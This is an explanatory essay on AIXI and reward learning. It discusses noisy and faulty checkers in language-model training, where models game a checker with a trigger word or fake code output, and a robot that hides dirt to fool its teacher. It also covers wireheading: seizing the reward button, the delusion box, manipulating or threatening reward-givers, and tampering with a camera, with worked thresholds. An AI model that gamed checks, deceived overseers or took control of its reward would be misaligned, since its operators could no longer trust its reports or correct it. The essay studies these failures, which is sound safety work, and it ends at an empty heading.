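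He suggests that the robot's reward should combine its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body, with rewards and punishments from teachers. The designers must then decide how much each counts. Suppose the battery level and the teacher's mark both run from 0 to 1, and the battery counts for 80% of the reward and the mark for 20%. A robot that sits on its charger all day, with a full battery and a mark of 0, earns 0.8. One that works perfectly with a half-full battery earns 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The robot would stay on the charger, although both parts of its reward seem sensible.

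AIXI has no separate training phase and maximizes reward from the first cycle. Its teacher's early rewards therefore count in the same sum as all later ones, and they are also its first evidence about what people reward. Hutter expects this upbringing to have lasting effects. He thinks AIXI would probably end its own existence if its teachers had raised it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards, but probably not if they had raised it to expect minimal reward. By contrast, the agent in Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* pursues a temporary training goal until time step $M$, then switches to its permanent goal. Its designers have to choose $M$, or let the agent set it by checking how accurate its predictions have become.

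### What "the right direction" assumes

Hutter adds that the teachers can be "rather crude", as long as their rewards lean in the "right" direction. He doesn't define this, but the simplest reading is that good behaviour earns more reward than bad behaviour on average. Suppose a teacher approves of well-cleaned rooms 70% of the time and badly cleaned rooms 40% of the time. Once AIXI has learned these rates, it will clean well, even though the teacher is often wrong. If the teacher approved of only 30% of the well-cleaned rooms and still 40% of the badly cleaned ones, AIXI would clean badly.

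Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a formal version of this for language models. They studied a kind of training in which the model writes several answers to a question, an automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and the model becomes more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average. The checker makes random mistakes. The result depends on

$$J = \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{right answer}) - \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

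which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for the first teacher above. If $J$ is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the checker's mistakes only slow this down. If $J$ is zero the model doesn't improve, and if it is negative the wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point at $J = 0$ when they corrupted the rewards of a model that was learning to write Python programs.

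This supports Hutter's remark, with some exceptions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect checkers. In one of them, a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 4.82% to 72.02% although the experimenters had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% when the rewards were correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.4 and should only have slowed it down.

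The more serious restriction is that the mistakes must be random, so that a model cannot learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested non-random mistakes by training language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and building specific faults into the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as good as with a perfect checker. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, the models stopped improving at a mediocre level, because nearly every answer earned a reward.

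In two other versions, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", one model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start of training, so a low initial error rate does not show that a checker is safe.

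These experiments concern language models that learn by trial and error, which exploit a fault only if they produce its trigger often enough to learn from it. AIXI could exploit a fault on its first attempt, because it could infer from its other experience that a teacher will approve of something it has never done, just as it could predict in the lever game that an untried lever would give reward. For AIXI, "the right direction" therefore has to mean that the best good plan has at least as high an expected reward as any bad plan AIXI can find, not just that the average is good over the behaviour the teacher has seen so far.

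The sizes of the rewards matter too, because AIXI maximizes an expected total. Suppose a teacher gives 1 for a spotless room, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a broken vase. The order is right, but the teacher grades strictly and actually values an acceptable room at 0.95. A fast cleaning method leaves the room spotless 60% of the time and breaks a vase 40% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.6, so AIXI chooses it over a careful method that always leaves the room acceptable and earns 0.5. By the teacher's actual values, the careful method is better, because it is worth 0.95 and the fast one only 0.6.

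### How much the designers have to know

If teachers are so fallible, the designers might prefer to write the goal into the agent. Hibbard considers this option in three cases, which differ in how much the designers know about the environment.

If the designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program a model of it into the agent and define the goal in terms of that model. Checkmate, for instance, is a property of the position on the board.

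If the designers know some of the environment, as with the physical world, the agent has to learn the model itself, but the designers can describe things they expect it to contain. In Hibbard's example, utility is 1 when a man called John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers might supply Smith's name, address and photographs, and the agent would have to find the part of its learned model that matches them. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking.

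In the third case, the designers know nothing about the environment, so they can't define a utility function over a model of it because they don't know what the model will contain. Hibbard says that observed reward is "one answer" here, since AIXI's goal is defined only in terms of a number in the percept and works in any environment. But he adds that if the number accurately reflects what the agent should be doing, that is already significant knowledge about the environment, so the third case no longer applies.

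The designers can define AIXI's goal as the reward it receives even if they send it to a place that nobody knows anything about. But a high total isn't evidence that AIXI is behaving as they would want unless something there gives more reward for that behaviour. Reward lets the designers leave their knowledge out of the agent's program, but somebody still has to have that knowledge and use it when giving rewards. A human operator can do this without writing the knowledge down.

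### Judging instead of describing

Leaving the knowledge in someone's head helps because people can often recognize a good result they couldn't have described. The person looking at paintings in Hutter's earlier example doesn't need a theory of taste. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the more ambitious example of a designer who could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. They argue that the promise of machines more capable than people depends on rewarding outcomes this way, since a machine that only imitates human actions isn't rewarded for finding anything new.

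A person who judges results also needs to judge only those that occur, whereas a written goal has to cover everything the agent might bring about. But AIXI chooses its actions before the person judges the results, so it has to predict the judgment from its prior, its observations and the rewards it has already received. It can learn what a clean floor and a broken vase are from its observations, but it has to learn which of them the person wants from the rewards.

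Marklund and colleagues calculated how much information this can require. In their model, $r^*$ is what the designer really wants and $\hat r$ is the approximation the agent maximizes. They call an outcome's attainability the probability that an agent which knows its environment could bring the outcome about if it tried, averaged over possible environments. With $p$ for the highest attainability of any outcome, their theorem states that an agent can perform acceptably only if

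$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(b)\bigr)$$

The left side is the number of bits that $\hat r$ contains about $r^*$. On the right, $V^\dagger$ is the lowest acceptable performance, and $b$ is slightly above what an agent would achieve by maximizing a goal unrelated to the designer's. The term $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart $V^\dagger$ and $b$ are, treated as probabilities. If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 0.01, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 2.3 bits. With those values, if no outcome has an attainability above one in a thousand, the designer must convey at least 2,300 bits.

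The factor $1/p$ appears because any one good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to give the agent a list of alternatives. If one in a thousand is attainable, the agent would have to go through about a thousand before finding one it could achieve. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a realistic programming agent might need a list of millions or billions. Even the 2,300 bits would take at least 2,300 rewards if they had to come from rewards alone, at one bit per reward.

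The theorem relies on the strong assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a version in which the agent can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and argue that the number of bits would probably remain very large. AIXI generalizes much more freely, because it looks for short programs that explain all the rewards at once. If a 200-bit program produced all of a person's verdicts, 200 bits would be enough to identify it. How much a teacher must convey therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that captures human preferences, which nobody knows.

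### The dirt under the rug

Even a patient teacher can only reward what they notice. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), a simulated robot cleans a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up the dirt and carry it to a bin, one load at a time, or lay a rug over it. The reward imitates a cheap sensor by counting the cells that don't look dirty. A second score measures what the designers want, and counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. Laying a rug takes less work, and the robot has no reason, under this reward, to prefer the bin.

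If a person who sees only the visible floor replaces the sensor, and AIXI controls the robot, a program in which the reward depends on all the dirt in the house will fit at first. AIXI discards it the first time the person approves of a floor with dirt under the rug. A program in which the reward depends on visible dirt keeps fitting. AIXI has then learned the reward process correctly, and the bound on its prediction errors still holds, but the reward process itself is faulty.

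Suspicion would not solve the person's problem. Suppose they value dirt in the bin at 1, dirt left on the floor at 0 and dirt under the rug at −1. When the floor looks clean, they assign some probability to the dirt being under the rug and give the expected value as the reward. Part of the reward also depends on the battery, as in Hutter's robot. A trip to the bin lowers the reward by 0.1, and making the trip and then showing what is in the bin lowers it by 0.3.

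| What the robot does with the dirt | Real value | Reward if the person suspects the rug at 10% | Reward if the person suspects the rug at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides it under the rug | −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Puts it in the bin | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Puts it in the bin and shows the person | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The robot hides the dirt if the person is trusting and wastes energy on demonstrations if the person is more suspicious. It never puts the dirt in the bin, which the person would like best, because hiding it looks the same and uses less energy.

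Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call the first failure "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". They studied systems that learn from human judgements when the human sees only part of what happened. For cases where the state of the world fully determines what the human sees, they proved that the system shows at least one of these failures whenever the behaviour that looks best to the human isn't the best and the best behaviour doesn't look best. The gap between appearance and reality would close if the human knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic.

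The person could start looking under the rug, but the robot might then use the space behind the sofa. Marklund and colleagues agree that designers can usually correct a particular failure once they know about it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

The essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* makes a similar argument about people who inspect possible futures and choose the one they like best. An unlimited search will find futures that are extremely good at passing even the most careful inspection, and these are unlikely to be the best ones to live in. The essay recommends a weaker search. People might accept the first future that seems good enough, or consider only the results of 25 yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million futures, probably none of them designed to impress an inspector. AIXI always takes the action with the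 highest expected reward, so it can't accept one that is merely good enough. Its designers could still limit its search, since they choose its possible actions and its lifetime. An AIXI with two possible actions and a lifetime of 25 cycles also has about 33 million courses of action, but those limits would prevent it from doing much cleaning.

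## Can AIXI stay wrong about what is rewarded?

The robot that hides dirt under the rug has learned its reward process correctly. AIXI can also fail by never learning what its teacher would reward.

In the lever game, AIXI could predict every reward from A and still be wrong about B, because it never pressed B and its estimate for B depended on its prior. In *Bad Universal Priors*, Leike and Hutter studied how badly this can turn out.

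### A prior that makes all actions equal

Leike and Hutter obtained bad priors by choosing unusual universal machines. Their "indifference prior" applies to an AIXI with a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. When AIXI has two possible actions, every program for the new machine starts with a key of $m$ bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, the machine replaces AIXI's action with the other one before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as it would on an ordinary machine. All keys have the same length, so they have the same weight.

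In the lever game with three presses, *Always-A* now comes in eight versions, one for each key. Half of them swap the levers on the first press, so A and B are equally likely to pay. Even if AIXI works out from the first reward that the levers were swapped, it learns nothing about the second press, which has its own bit of the key. The same is true of every other program. Whatever AIXI does, the actions that reach the program are as random as coin tosses, so every plan has the same expected total reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

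This machine is contrived. It has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the designers extend the lifetime without changing the machine. But it is universal, and its prior gives some weight to every computable environment, which is all that AIXI's definition requires.

### A prior that punishes deviation

The second construction, the "dogmatic prior", makes AIXI follow a fixed policy. Any computable policy will do, and "always press A" is a simple one. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture. Leike and Hutter add an environment $\nu$, which we can call *Trap*. It produces the same percepts as $\xi$ for as long as AIXI follows the policy. After the first deviation, the reward is 0 forever. The new mixture is

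$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, *Trap* has ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture, so their probabilities are 10/11 and 1/11. Suppose AIXI has pressed A often enough to know that it pays 0.3. With values expressed as average reward per cycle, its choice looks like this:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Value of staying with A | Value of pressing B |
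|---|---|---|---|
| *Trap* | 10/11 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Ordinary mixture | 1/11 | 0.3 | at most 1 |
| Expected value | | 0.3 | at most 0.09 |

AIXI presses A, and as long as it does, the two hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the odds are still ten to one after a million presses. Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI keeps following the policy whenever the policy's expected reward under the ordinary mixture is more than $\varepsilon$.

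A single reward from lever B would refute *Trap*, but AIXI never presses B. A teacher can't correct this belief either, because *Trap* copies the ordinary mixture's observations as well as its rewards. Even a film of another robot earning 1 at lever B would leave the odds between the two unchanged.

The teacher could reduce the reward for A. If the reward for A were only 0.05 and B's value under the ordinary mixture were 0.6, pressing B would be worth about 0.055, and AIXI would try it. The teacher could also take over and press B once, since AIXI learns from the actions in its history regardless of who chose them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the general point that a Bayesian agent may explore too little to learn to act optimally, but can learn enough if another policy does the exploring. In either case, the teacher must first notice that AIXI isn't pressing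 B.

The same prior can make AIXI fail at very simple tasks. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the fixed policy gets every third bit right. AIXI then earns 1/3 per cycle, while tossing a coin would earn 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that an AIXI with a horizon of one cycle succeeds at this task because it ignores later punishment.

They consider both machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can imitate each other with short translation programs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs only four extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the translation program has to include the fixed policy, so the test would exclude complicated dogmas but not one as simple as "always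 press A". Leike and Hutter object that the test only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

### Intelligence under someone else's prior

These priors also affect AIXI's score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which they defined as an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

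Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI can get almost the lowest possible score when the score is calculated with a different prior from its own. An agent that plans as carefully as AIXI but tries to minimize its reward gets the lowest score, and some computable policy scores almost as badly. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior for that policy, it will follow the policy until the remaining rewards are too heavily discounted to matter, so its score will be nearly as low.

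It is even easier to leave AIXI unchanged and change the test. Suppose AIXI's first action is A. The test can put 99% of its weight on an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after A and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99. A similar test can give an agent that does nothing a score close to the maximum.

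Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has this property, because for any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy and punishes the rival. They concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", one that depends on the choice of universal machine.

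### When AIXI stops looking

A more sensible prior would not remove the problem entirely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* presents a theorem by Laurent Orseau showing that, for every universal prior, there is an environment in which AIXI eventually falls short of the best possible value by 1/2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and never recovers. Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worthwhile, so it doesn't find out if the environment later changes.

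*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a small example, which we can describe with levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives 0 until some unknown cycle $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to B never giving a reward, and probability $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each starting cycle $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ Each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous cycle's, and values are again averages per cycle.

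In cycle 0, there is a 1/4 chance that B already pays. Trying it once, and going back to A if it fails, is worth

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875$$

which is more than the 0.5 from always pressing A. But suppose the agent tries B in cycle 100 and gets nothing. The probability that B will never pay is now 102/103, or about 99%. Another try is worth at most $\frac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}$, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. The agent therefore never tries B again. If B starts paying in cycle 200, perhaps because the person who gives the rewards has changed their mind about what they want, the agent goes on earning 0.5 when it could earn 1.

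Genewein and colleagues write that AIXI solves the trade-off between exploring and using what it knows "automatically, or rather, implicitly". The agent's early attempt at B is an example. They also say that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, and that it doesn't earn the most reward possible in every environment. Leike and Hutter's results are compatible with these claims because they concern a different standard.

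AIXI is by definition Bayes-optimal, which means that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior. By that standard, the agent in the example is right to give up on B, since B will probably never give any reward. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its value eventually approaches the best available in the true environment, whichever environment that is. Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

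AIXI can meet both standards in narrower settings. Leike and Hutter's example is an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can always return to any state. If the agent also looks further and further ahead as time passes, exploring everything takes up a shrinking share of its horizon and becomes worthwhile.

### Making the agent explore

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a strong and a weak version of the second standard. In the strong version, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero. In the weak version, only its average shortfall over time must shrink to zero, so serious mistakes can continue if they take up a smaller and smaller share of the agent's time. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent can achieve the strong version. Later work limited this result to agents that never act at random. An agent that sometimes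 acts at random can explore with probability $1/t$ in cycle $t$. This probability falls to zero, but the agent still explores infinitely often.

One remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration is Thompson sampling. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) applied it to this setting in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts as if that environment were real for long enough to cover most of its discounted future, and then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering all but 1% of the future takes 44 cycles.

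In the lever example, suppose the agent has pressed A ever since its failed attempt in cycle 100. In cycle 200, about one draw in 200 is an environment where B already gives reward, and the agent tries B when it draws one. With the dogmatic prior, about one draw in eleven comes from the ordinary mixture, without the threat of *Trap*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors.

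Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall of a Thompson sampling agent goes to zero in every computable environment, though they could not say how fast. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it sometimes acts on a wrong hypothesis for a whole horizon. It can also lose a lot of reward while it learns. In a version of one of their examples, the first lever gives a reward of 0.99, one of 1,000 other levers gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over a horizon of 1,000 cycles, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first lever and gets 10 less reward than an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 500.

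Another remedy is optimism. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, gave their agent a finite list of environments. It acts on whichever one promises the most reward among those that still fit the history. Either the agent receives the promised reward, or the environment makes a wrong prediction and comes off the list. A low prior weight can't hide a good action from this agent, because it ignores the weights. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the agent falls short of the best value by more than $\delta$ in at most

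$$|\mathcal{M}| \cdot \frac{\ln\bigl(\delta(1-\gamma)\bigr)}{\gamma - 1}$$

cycles, where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of environments on the list and $\gamma$ is the discount. With 100 environments, a discount of 0.9 and a $\delta$ of one tenth of the maximum value, this is about 2,300 cycles. They extended the main result to environments that involve chance, but their proof needs a finite list or one that behaves much like it. Among all computable environments, there is always another one that promises a fortune for something the agent hasn't tried.

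Knowledge-seeking agents explore more deliberately. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe a version whose utility is the reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in, measured in bits. In the original lever game, after the first press of A had paid, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 represented about 0.72 bits of uncertainty. The second press removed all of it, so that press would be worth about 0.72 to this agent, whatever the reward. A lever that pays at random with known odds would be worth nothing to it.

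An agent that seeks only knowledge ignores reward, so researchers combine the two aims. BayesExp behaves like AIXI until the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, and then explores for a whole horizon. It achieves the weak version of asymptotic optimality if its horizon doesn't grow too fast. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) achieved the strong version in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* with an agent called Inq, provided that its horizon doesn't keep growing. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length. The more information it expects from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step, and it decides again at every step. Its prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so it has a finite amount to learn and its exploration gradually fades.

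### Traps

All of these agents can enter situations they can't leave. Hutter's standard example has two possible environments. In one, lever A leads to a reward of 0 forever and lever B to a reward of 1 forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it finds out when it can no longer undo the choice.

Asymptotic optimality gives an agent no reason to avoid traps. Leike and colleagues point out that once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore equally optimal, so the agent still counts as asymptotically optimal. Worse, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it leads to high reward. They did show that Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle, compared with the best informed policy, goes to zero, but they had to assume that the agent can recover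 from its mistakes.

Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this in a 2020 paper. Suppose an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and its true environment never puts it in a position to receive close to the maximum reward forever. Then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses any real chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", their term for being so restricted that it can't destroy itself. A slightly weaker result holds for weak asymptotic optimality.

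The proof relies on the fact that however often an agent has tried something, there is a computable environment in which one more try brings the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped trying would fail in that environment, so it has to keep trying everything, including dangerous actions. If each attempt at such an action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%.

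Random actions carry the same danger. An agent like the one in *A Model-Free Universal AI* might act at random once in 1,000 cycles. If one of its two levers is always fatal, it will press that lever after about 2,000 cycles on average, even if it has correctly predicted that doing so is fatal.

AIXI can avoid this because it is free to stop exploring. Given their result, Cohen and colleagues call that "reasonable behavior". As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose the action. It does this more often when it expects to learn more, and the probability that it does so falls to zero over time. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would. In a simple simulated world with a trap, it did better than both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. But it may never discover a much better strategy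 than its mentor's, and its designers have to find a mentor who avoids the traps.

### The prior as part of the reward specification

Two teams might hire the same teacher, who gives a reward of 0.3 for pressing A and 1 for pressing B. The first team's AIXI has an ordinary prior, tries B and stays with it. The second team's AIXI has a dogmatic prior and always presses A. Neither team wrote a reward function, but the agents act differently because they started with different expectations about rewards they had not yet received.

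A team that chooses a universal machine therefore also chooses what AIXI will initially expect people to reward. These expectations work like an unstated part of the reward specification. Experience can correct them, unlike a reward function written into the agent, but only where AIXI gathers evidence. If AIXI never tries an action, it may never correct the expectation its prior gave it, even if the teacher would reward that action generously.

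Exploration makes AIXI less dependent on its prior, but where mistakes are permanent, somebody has to supply the right expectations in advance. A cleaning robot cannot safely learn by trial and error that falling down the stairs will destroy it. It needs a prior, a mentor or other evidence that keeps it away from the edge. If its prior predicts that the stairs are dangerous, it will avoid them, just as a robot whose prior wrongly predicts danger in the kitchen will avoid the kitchen. Neither robot will find out whether its prediction is correct.

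## Does AIXI pursue the task or the reward signal?

Suppose that AIXI has a sensible prior, a patient teacher and enough experience to predict correctly how much reward any action will bring. These predictions cover cleaning, but also what happens if the robot takes the teacher's reward button and presses it itself.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like, hoping that it will use its intelligence to work out what they want. But AIXI can get more reward by taking control of the button, so it will use its intelligence to do that.

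This is an example of wireheading, which *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines as manipulating the process that measures reward. The paper treats it as a special case of reward hacking. In other kinds of reward hacking, the measurement works as designed but is a poor guide to what the designers want. For example, the robot that hid dirt under a rug had a sensor that correctly measured the visible dirt. If the robot had taped a photograph of a clean floor over the sensor, it would have been wireheading. Measuring the dirt in the bin instead would remove the reward for hiding dirt under the rug, but the robot could just as easily hold up a photograph of a full bin. The paper therefore argues that wireheading calls for designs in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

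If people give the reward, the agent can also interfere with them. According to Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI discussed the possibility that the agent would manipulate or threaten the humans who reward it. In 2001, Hibbard had proposed that machines learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. He later acknowledged that such a machine might alter people to make them express more happiness.

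AIXI's formal definition doesn't rule out interfering with the reward signal. AIXI can't write to the tape on which its reward arrives, but the teacher, the button and the wire between them are all part of the environment, which AIXI's actions can change.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau represented all such shortcuts with one imaginary device, the delusion box. They divided the environment into an inner environment, which contains the task, and the box, which every percept passes through on its way to the agent. One part of each action acts on the inner environment, and the other is a program that the box applies to the next percept. At first the box leaves percepts unchanged, but the agent can send it any program, such as "keep the image and set the reward to 1".

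Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let $P$ be the probability AIXI assigns to the box existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Trying to use the box is worth at least $P \times 1$, since the attempt might earn nothing if there is no box. Not using it is worth at most $P r + (1-P) \times 1$, since no plan can earn more than 1 per step. AIXI will therefore use the box if

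$$P > P r + (1-P), \qquad \text{which simplifies to} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, AIXI will use the box once the probability it assigns to the box existing exceeds 0.67. If $r$ is 0.9, the threshold is 0.91, because AIXI has less to gain. The threshold is below 1 whenever $r$ is below 1, so AIXI will use the box if it becomes confident enough.

AIXI may also start trying to use the box much earlier, because the calculation was based on an assumption that favours honest work, namely that it would earn the maximum if there were no box. If honest work instead earns 0.5 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing, the threshold falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

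Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", rather than theorems with proofs. The algebra is sound, but it assumes the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as necessary. AIXI doesn't know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it has to discover the box, and it doesn't always explore enough to do so. With a dogmatic prior for a policy that never sends the box a program, $P$ could stay low forever. The result is therefore that AIXI uses the box if it becomes confident that there is one.

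Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to three other agents. The first has a goal that it recognizes from its observations, and the utility of reaching that goal halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box, and the box can produce the right observations in three, this agent will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1%. The second agent seeks to predict its inputs, so it will have the box produce a predictable sequence. Only the third, the knowledge-seeking agent, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from percepts it wrote itself.

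AIXI only has to replace its reward, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare AIXI to a drug user who can still reason and perceive the world accurately. They also argue that if the environment could alter the agent's code, an agent like AIXI would behave like one that only tries to survive.

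*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demo for agents of this type, includes a simpler version of the problem. The agent moves around a grid, and one tile lets it modify its sensors so that every reward becomes about $10^{16}$, the largest whole number that JavaScript handles safely. An agent earning 100 per step without the tile would need about 100 trillion steps to match the reward from one step after visiting it. *AIXIjs* concludes that wireheading is "almost by definition" the most rational choice for an agent that maximizes reward.

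### Two explanations of the same rewards

The delusion box shows what AIXI would do once it knew of a shortcut. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that an advanced agent would think of the shortcut on its own and have a reason to test it.

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" begins by assuming that the designers have solved the problem of what to reward. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, so an agent can't raise the number by hiding dirt under a rug. A camera films the number, a program reads it from the image, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

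The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses:

- The *box hypothesis* is that reward equals the number on the box.
- The *camera hypothesis* is that reward equals the number the camera sees.

The two numbers have always been the same, so both hypotheses fit every past reward equally well, and AIXI would keep both. Other hypotheses also fit, such as one in which reward equals the number travelling down the wire behind the camera. The same ambiguity arises when a human operator provides the reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter describe an agent that considers whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or only on what somebody types on a certain keyboard.

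The agent can separate the hypotheses by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera, as Cohen and Hutter describe in an article for The Decoder. If the paper shows 1 and the box shows 0.3, the reward will be 1, because the camera records only the paper. This refutes the box hypothesis. From then on, the agent will try to keep a 1 in front of the camera.

AIXI's goal, the total reward, doesn't change when this happens. The box hypothesis was only a prediction about where the reward would come from. Before the test, improving the world was the best way AIXI knew to get a high reward.

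The magic box separates this problem from that of a badly chosen reward, because the designers specified the reward correctly and the agent still stopped pursuing what they wanted. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this kind of failure because it suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the failure by specifying the reward correctly.

### When the test pays

Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and the number on the box depends on how much useful work it does in each step. Useful work earns 0.6 per step under both hypotheses. Covering the camera with a paper with a 1 written on it takes a whole step, so AIXI does no useful work in that step.

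| Plan | Total if the box hypothesis is true | Total if the camera hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|
| Work for all 100 steps | 60 | 60 |
| Cover the camera for one step, then do whatever pays best | 0 + 99 × 0.6 = 59.4 | 1 + 99 × 1 = 100 |

The test risks 0.6 for a possible gain of 40. If $p$ is the probability of the camera hypothesis, the test pays when

$$100p + 59.4(1-p) > 60, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \frac{0.6}{40.6} \approx 1.5\%$$

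Ring and Orseau's condition gives a threshold of 71% when honest work earns 0.6. The difference arises mainly because they compare using the box with not using it, whereas this agent can try the shortcut once and go back to work if it fails.

With $n$ steps left, the test is worth running if $p$ is greater than $0.6/(0.4n + 0.6)$. If the shortest program for the camera hypothesis is $b$ bits longer than the one for the box hypothesis, AIXI's prior odds in favour of the camera hypothesis are $2^{-b}$ to 1, and the test is worth running if $2^{-b} > 1.5/n$.

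| Steps left | Probability of the camera hypothesis above which the test pays | Most extra bits its program can have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | none (it must be shorter) |
| 5 | 23% | 1 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.015% | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015% | 19 |

Each doubling of the time left allows about one more bit of difference in program length. A long lifetime therefore makes AIXI willing to test quite unlikely ideas about its reward, but a modest difference in length can still prevent the test.

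### The assumptions and their critics

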